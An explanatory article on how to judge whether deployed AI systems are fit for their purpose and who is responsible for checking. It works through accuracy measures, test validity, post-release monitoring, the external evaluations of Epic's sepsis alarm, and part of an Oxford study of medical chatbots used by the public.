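# Fitness-for-purpose evaluation of deployed AI systems and who is responsible for it

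## What it means for an AI system to be fit for its purpose

An AI system is fit for its purpose if it does the job that an organisation deployed it to do, for the people who use it and in the conditions where they use it. The phrase also applies to ordinary goods, such as a ladder, which a buyer can expect to bear a person's weight. Fitness is harder to check in an AI system, because a fraud score or a medical warning looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, and software that works in one hospital may fail in the next. An evaluation of fitness therefore compares the system's stated purpose, meaning the use that a developer or deployer gives for it, with results from actual use. The term "intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act is narrower and covers only the use that the developer specifies.

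Failures can do great harm before anyone makes that comparison. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how MIDAS, an automated system in the US state of Michigan, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

### Models, systems and the people around them

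A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the whole product, including the model, data sources, filters, interface and settings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from laws, standards and academic papers, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model". It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, while a system adds other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes a similar distinction. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) also includes the people and processes that operate the system and act on its outputs. This wider definition is more useful for judging fitness, because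 even a correct warning is useless if nobody reads it.

Who is at fault can depend on the boundary between the model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output.

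Even one setting can change the result. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, at its default setting to compare photos of members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. It returned 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold (the score above which the software reports a match) at 95% or 99%. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read. A test of the model alone could not have shown which threshold a police department would use.

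Any such system involves four roles. The developer builds the model or system ("provider" in EU law, or "vendor" when it sells). The deployer, such as a hospital, city or bank, puts the system to use. The user works with it directly. An affected person lives with the consequences and may never see the system. When the tenant screening company RealPage attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, the user was the landlord who read the report. Jackson lost a place in low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with a nine-year-old daughter. A survey of landlords' satisfaction would not have found this error, so an evaluation that collects evidence only from users can miss the people whom the system harms most.

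One organisation can hold several roles. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models or systems. By that definition, a hospital that adapts a purchased model to its own patients is a developer as well as a deployer.

### Three definitions of a system that works

Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of a working AI product and object to each. One, from the dictionary, is fitness for the product's intended use, which they call useful but incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Under this definition, software sold to identify criminals from photographs of faces is correctly judged unfit. The difficulty arises when a tester assumes the purpose is achievable, scores the software against arrest records and reports a respectable figure for an ability that does not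 exist.

A product might instead count as working if it does what the vendor claims, which is easier to check. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats checking claims as a distinct kind of evaluation and notes that it suits yes-or-no findings. But the vendor chooses the specification, and may choose one that does not solve the buyer's problem. An appointment system can meet its promised response time and still book two patients into the same slot. NTIA therefore describes another kind of evaluation, with criteria that do not depend on anyone's claims.

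The remaining definition is that a product works if it meets stakeholders' expectations. This definition considers tenants and patients as well as buyers, but Raji and colleagues find it too broad because it mixes performance with wider ethical concerns. People may reasonably expect a product to respect their privacy, but it can do so and still not work. Mixing the two also causes problems in practice. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of AI hiring tools concentrate on whether the tool selects protected groups at no less than 80% of the usual rate, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions.

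A workable definition of fitness for purpose is how well a system does its stated job for its real users in its real setting. Testers still judge the system against its stated job, but the vendor doesn't choose the test conditions. The definition covers unequal error rates, since a system that works for only some of its users is doing only part of its job. It doesn't settle whether the job is possible, so a tester still has to ask that before measuring anything.

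### Four groups of failure

Raji and colleagues lacked a precise definition of functionality, so they instead classified how products fail. They began with a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept a case if someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They divided these among themselves, tagged each with an element or cause of failure, and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. They then picked well-known cases from the press and academic literature as illustrations.

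The first category in the resulting taxonomy is impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from a person's appearance, although the two have no plausible connection. Other tasks are impossible for practical reasons. Predictive policing, for example, would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, which nobody has.

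Engineering failures arise from choices made during development. For example, Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to discard two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and values that made no sense, and they derived the formula from the rest.

AI systems fail after deployment when they are used in conditions their designers did not plan for. For example, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year, which greatly raised the chance of a false identification.

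Communication failures concern what sellers and researchers tell others about a system. The start-up ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

The taxonomy shows how systems fail but not how often, because journalists report scandals and the repository has no count of the systems that worked. The cases also end in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and some of the weaknesses listed belong to models that are now obsolete. The categories of failure have stayed more relevant, because a stronger model cannot supply crime data that nobody recorded or stop a police officer from uploading a bad photograph.

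### Basic measures of accuracy

Many AI systems sort cases into two groups, such as ill and well or fraudulent and honest. Suppose a hospital runs an alarm on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition the alarm is meant to detect.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 (true positives, TP) | 95 (false positives, FP) |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 855 (true negatives, TN) |

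Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the alarm catches:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%

Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the alarm correctly leaves alone:

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 855 / 950 = 90%

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 135 ≈ 30%

So seven out of ten alarms can be false even when a system has respectable sensitivity and specificity. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, for a PPV of about 67%. Because PPV depends on how common the condition is where the system runs, a figure from one hospital does not carry over to another. Plain accuracy,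 the share of all cases that the system gets right, can mislead even more. In the original example, a system that never raised an alarm would be right for 950 of the 1,000 patients but miss all 50 who had the condition.

Most such systems first produce a score and sound the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold, and the area under it, or AUROC, condenses the curve into one number. It has a simple interpretation:

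AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it (a tie counts as half)

Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three well patients score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one well patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Developers like the measure because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common the condition is. For the same reason, a nurse can't tell from it how many alarms to expect in a shift, or how many will be false.

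Neglecting false positives can ruin people's lives. After a BBC programme exposed cheating in English tests for UK visas, the testing company ETS ran voice recognition software over the recordings to find people who had sat the test for someone else. Raji and colleagues cite the UK's National Audit Office, which reported that ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and that the Home Office started cancelling visas without the expertise to validate the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If the error rate is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, these estimates imply that ETS wrongly invalidated about 340 to 10,200 tests.

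### Whether a test measures the right thing

All these formulas depend on the recorded answers being the right ones to score against. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as a personality trait. *Reasoning* is also a construct. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, uses school word problems as a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning and scores a model on whether its answer exactly matches the correct one.

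Researchers check for construct validity in several ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) places two of them, both based on correlations between tests, at the core of the original idea. Different tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should give results that agree with one another (convergent validity), and that agree more closely than they do with results from tests of some other ability (discriminant validity). For fitness for purpose, ecological validity, or how closely the test resembles the real setting, matters at least as much.

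In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. In one of the paper's examples, examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

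A valid test result may still apply only to the place where the test was done. External validation means testing a system on people or data from outside the place where its developer built it. A model may have learned patterns specific to one hospital, such as which patients its doctors send for a scan, along with the signs of disease. Tests on held-back records from the same hospital will not reveal this, because those records contain the same patterns. Artificial variation is a poor substitute for a new setting. Raji and colleagues cite work on image recognition models that failed when the real lighting or pose changed, even though developers had tested them with synthetic distortions.

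### Which claim a measurement supports

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data from a deployed system, although realistic, often does not settle whether the system is fit for its purpose, because organisations collect such data for other reasons. Their example is California, which required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and each disengagement (broadly, each time the automated system gave up control). Commentators have been tempted to rank the companies by disengagement rate, but the state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between them. The rates are hard to compare because one company may test on empty roads and another in a city centre.

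They describe several mismatches between data and claim. In a construct mismatch, the event counted doesn't measure the ability claimed. For example, a car with few disengagements may still not drive safely. In an exposure mismatch, failures are counted without considering how many opportunities there were for them. A fleet with 20 crashes in ten million miles has a better record than one with 10 crashes in a million. In a domain mismatch, a result is applied to roads, weather or users other than those it came from. Capture mismatches occur because companies log and report different things, and in US federal crash reports one crash can appear more than once.

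Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first states a claim and then specifies the outcome, exposure, conditions, recording method and comparison that would support it. The evaluator asks which claim a measurement supports, under what conditions and on what assumptions, rather than what score the system achieved. The proposal is conceptual, and Lin and colleagues do not test it on a real system, but it is easy to apply elsewhere. For example, "Our chatbot answered 90% of questions" might be a good measurement of how often the chatbot replied but no evidence that the replies were correct.

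The paper also points out that a system's operator usually holds the best evidence, including mileage, logs and the circumstances of each failure, but has an interest in the result. After Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 7.14 million miles with only riders aboard, researchers could compare their crashes with human benchmarks because they had the company's mileage data, which public crash databases do not contain. Lin and colleagues would not exclude operators, because doing so would often make rigorous evaluation impossible. They suggest open methods, outside audits and independent replication where feasible.

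### Why testing before release is not enough

An AI system can fail after release even if its developer chose a valid test, ran it at several outside sites and stated its claim precisely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The report (NIST AI 800-4), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so a system that gives a good answer once may not do so again.

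A system's performance can also drift, or change over time, as its users, its data or the system itself change. Drift often causes no visible fault. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can stay online and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. Workshop participants wanted to know how to tell when a model has gone stale, and Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a remaining barrier.

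Before release, testers have a labelled dataset to compare a system's outputs with. Once the system is in use, they still need correct answers to detect a decline in performance, but these often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Sometimes acting on a system's warning makes it impossible to check whether the warning was right. If an engineer replaces a part that the system has flagged, nobody learns whether the part would have failed.

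Even with correct answers, someone has to decide what performance counts as normal and how large a drop should trigger action. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established such baselines, and called for thresholds that would prompt a review. The report also found no generally trusted standards for monitoring methods. Because Rao and colleagues worked from published papers and notes of what practitioners said, they can show that these problems exist but not how common each one is.

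Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented an approach or tool for monitoring machine learning systems. Forty-five of those gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine tested the monitoring in live production. A deployer that buys a monitoring product may therefore have little more evidence that the monitor works than that the system it monitors does.

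The same review found organisational problems almost as often as any technical problem. Thirty sources reported gaps in skills or organisation, including unclear responsibilities and ownership split between teams. Responsibility also came up several times at the NIST workshops, and Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among their open questions. Participants also asked who could act on a fault once someone had found it.

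*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers of health AI track drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt it check whether it is safe in clinical work. This division is sensible, but it depends on both sides doing their part and sharing data that they often keep apart. If the developer has not tested a system in the setting where it will be used and the deployer assumes that it has, testing is left to anyone else who takes an interest. Hundreds of hospitals were already using one company's sepsis alarm when outside researchers published a test of how well it worked.

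## A hospital sepsis alarm tested by outsiders

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Fast treatment saves lives. But Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the alarm, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors are often unsure whether a patient has sepsis while it is unfolding, even though they can be certain afterwards. Software that warned doctors a few hours ahead would be valuable if they had not already recognized the sepsis themselves.

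Epic built the model from the records of about 405,000 patient visits and stays at three health systems. The model calculates a new risk score every 15 minutes from the vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record. Each hospital decides which score sets off an alarm. Epic told its customers that the model's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Singh became curious about such products after the university's health system asked Singh to chair a committee on machine learning. The health system had a licence for the sepsis model, which nobody independent had checked.

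### The 2021 test

Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at the university's own health system, Michigan Medicine, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (6.6%). The alarm's AUROC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value (PPV) was 12%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the specificity at that setting as 83%.

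The 12% follows from the other figures. Out of 10,000 patients, about 660 would develop sepsis and 9,340 would not.

True alarms = 33% of 660 ≈ 218

False alarms = 17% of 9,340 ≈ 1,588

PPV = 218 / (218 + 1,588) = 218 / 1,806 ≈ 12%

The alarm would sound for 18% of all patients and miss 442 of the 660 with sepsis. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even if the alarm caught all 660 cases while still sounding for 17% of patients without sepsis, its PPV would rise only to 29%.

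Some coverage misread the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, as the share of patients it classifies correctly. For example, MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. In the calculation above, it classifies about 80% correctly, though an alarm that never sounded would classify 93% correctly.

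The researchers also compared the alarm with doctors' existing practice. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. It missed 1,709, and 60% of those got timely antibiotics anyway. The false alarms also took up attention. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate. The software prompted staff to check this patient for sepsis two or three times a day, and the nurses worried that they were failing the patient.

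### Epic's reply and the dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed".

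The objection about the threshold answers only part of the criticism. A score of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught less than the third of cases caught at 6. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it covers every threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. An alarm that finds a few cases that doctors miss may be worth having, depending on what staff neglect while they check the other alarms. The researchers did not measure what staff neglected.

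Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. Epic had trained it on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had timed the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis, not which would meet the clinical criteria. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought that Epic had correctly measured something less useful to a doctor.

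The timing of a score matters because once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture or starts antibiotics, the software can raise the patient's score based on those entries in the record, without detecting anything new. Another Michigan team tested for this in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than chance, using only scores from before a blood culture order. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) concludes that the software could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

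### Results from other hospitals

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 encounters in Texas. Over a six-hour window, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Patel and colleagues searched for every published outside test of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 and found 22. For the sepsis model, they pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Nine of the 11 sites came from a single study, in which the AUROC ran from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others. Because results varied so much, a hospital can learn little from the average about how the model would perform on its own wards.

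Among Epic's other tools, the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, nearly matched the company's figure, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80. The readmission model scored 0.70 against 0.73, the end-of-life index 0.76 against 0.89, and the missed-appointment model 0.62 against 0.77. Some of the outside studies covered only unusual groups, such as cancer patients or people receiving antibiotics at home, which may explain part of the difference. All the sepsis studies in the review tested the original model, and Epic had a new one by the time the review was published.

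The original model's behaviour also changed over time. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alarms rose sharply when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022, using a large set of decision trees in place of a form of logistic regression. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

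In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its local records. They defined sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection (a culture order together with antibiotics) and a marked worsening in organ function. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score threshold at each site that would catch 60% of cases.

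| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 is much better than version 1. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and version 2 performed better at every site. Their results were also consistent with Epic's own figures for version 2, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

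Even so, at least 74% of alarms were false at every site. MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients, had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had a higher PPV because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The thresholds varied even more. Michigan missed 40% of cases at its threshold of 14. It would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would have faced far more false alarms at 14. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, even though all four had already tuned it. They think it works best on patients who arrive with sepsis or develop it soon afterwards, which would explain the weaker results at Michigan and Oregon, where more cases began later in the stay.

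The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the alarm caught from 60% to about 42%. Counting them is debatable, since there was little time to warn anyone, but a hospital that expects the alarm to cover all its sepsis patients should know that these were excluded.

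### Judging a whole stay or a single prediction

The PPV figures in the table treat each hospital stay as one case. An alarm counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. Suppose the alarm sounds on Monday morning, a nurse examines the patient and finds nothing, and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. That alarm counts as correct, even though it gave the nurse nothing to act on at the time. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct alarms came more than 81 hours before sepsis.

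The alternative is to judge each score separately by whether sepsis followed within a fixed time. This changes the results a great deal, because a patient who stays four days gets nearly 400 scores, almost all of them at times when sepsis is not about to start. Wong and colleagues kept the same thresholds and found the following.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
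| AUROC, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Alarms per case, within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alarms per case, within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Which result matters depends on what the hospital does with an alarm. The figure for the whole stay is reasonable if an alarm puts the patient on a list for closer observation, but the four-hour figure better reflects what a nurse will experience if an alarm sends them to the bedside at once.

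Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods to evaluate version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When they evaluated it by stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alarms for every true one. When they evaluated it by prediction, with an eight-hour window, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one.

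They argue that using one score per hospital stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, their version of the method took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which discarded any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it took the highest score from the whole stay. Ward staff could not choose scores this way, because they would need to know in advance when sepsis would start. Patients without sepsis also left much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them.

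The AUROC of 0.62 is well below what Wong and colleagues found for single predictions, and the lack of local tuning is probably not the only reason. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients with others at the same hour of their stay, then averaged the results. Most sepsis begins early, so a model tested on all hours together can get a higher AUROC just by giving new arrivals higher scores.

Hospitals often reduce the number of alarms by muting them for some hours after one sounds. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly cut the total, though most of the remaining alarms would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later correct one.

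### Silent testing and three definitions of sepsis

Testing an alarm while staff respond to it can also make the alarm look more accurate than it is. An alarm may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders are part of what defines a case, so the alarm itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the hospitals had switched on version 2, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated its accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis diagnoses did not change significantly.

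In a silent test, the software scores real patients in real time and stores the results, but staff do not see them. The scores therefore cannot affect treatment, and the record shows what would have happened without the alarm. Silent tests are also more realistic than tests on old records, because the software must use whatever data is available at that moment. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals already relied on the alarm. The best time for a silent test is therefore before a hospital switches the alarm on.

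In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it for nearly six months in 2024, over 198,494 encounters, without showing clinicians its predictions. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 comes from the rules for reporting hospital quality to Medicare and looks for signs of inflammation together with failing organs. The CDC definition requires a longer course of antibiotics, so it excludes more patients who only appeared to be infected.

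| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPV and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. More than twice as many patients have sepsis under the widest definition as under the narrowest, though both are applied to the same patients and scores. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or a PPV of 11.4%, but these come from different definitions. A buyer can't interpret either figure without knowing which definition the vendor used.

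The mix of patients matters about as much. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, most of whom were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether version 2 still depended on doctors' suspicions. Under Sepsis-3, using only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference. But using only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUROC to 0.75. A measure that summarises PPV across thresholds rose at the same time. This suggests that patients with sepsis made up a larger share of those remaining, so the AUROC may have fallen partly because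 the remaining patients were harder to tell apart. Wong and colleagues instead treated the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis as its start, and found that the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but the lactate result leaves some doubt about how much less.

### Whether patients did better

Even an accurate alarm helps nobody if doctors have already begun treatment, while a mediocre one may still do some good if it prompts a busy team to look again. Accuracy studies cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a silent test, because staff don't see the alerts.

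MetroHealth ran a randomised trial of Epic's model in its emergency department from August to December 2019. The trial must have used version 1. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on 598 patients. For 285 of them, a high score put a flag in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. For the other 313, the software recorded the time of the alarm but showed nothing. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others. Patients in the alarm group also spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the others. Doctors did not prescribe more antibiotics overall.

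The model that did badly in Michigan apparently helped patients in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that a validation study measures how well the model performs, whereas the trial measured whether doctors do better with it. The trial is the best evidence in the model's favour, but it covered one emergency department for five months. It also tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so some or most of the benefit may have come from the pharmacist, and the results may not apply to a hospital that installs the software without that arrangement.

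Other evidence for the model is weaker. Epic pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alarm was introduced. They distrust the result because the researchers identified cases from billing codes, and because an alarm can make staff notice milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases a year and 20 of the patients die. If staff also start recording 50 milder cases a year, one of them fatal, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though no lives have been saved.

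Trials of other companies' and hospitals' alarms have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a Thai hospital trial in which an alarm raised the share of sepsis patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, also from 2026, reports a trial that introduced a septic shock alarm at different sites in random order. In one group, 39.0% of patients received the intended early treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other, and the alarm had no material effect on shock.

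How a hospital responds to an alarm may matter as much as the score behind it. The US hospital group RWJBarnabas Health sent alarms from Epic's Deterioration Index straight to rapid response teams. In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) reports that mortality was 18% lower. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, more cautiously calls this an association.

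Neither of the large 2026 studies of version 2 measured whether it saved lives. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. both call for research on that question. A hospital could study it much as MetroHealth did, by showing the alarm for some patients and silently recording it for others.

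## Medical chatbots tested alone and with real users

The sepsis alarm reads the patient's record without help, but a medical chatbot depends on its user to choose which symptoms to mention and then decide what to do about the reply. Testing a chatbot by giving it a complete description of the case and grading its answer skips both steps.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much those steps matter. The Oxford-led team tested three large language models (LLMs), the models that generate chatbots' text, first alone and then with members of the public using them.

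### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key. Every scenario also included irrelevant details, so that readers had to work out which information mattered.

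Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action for up to two scenarios and named the conditions that had led them to it. Each group produced 600 answers. An answer on conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition in the key.

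The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the users' conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

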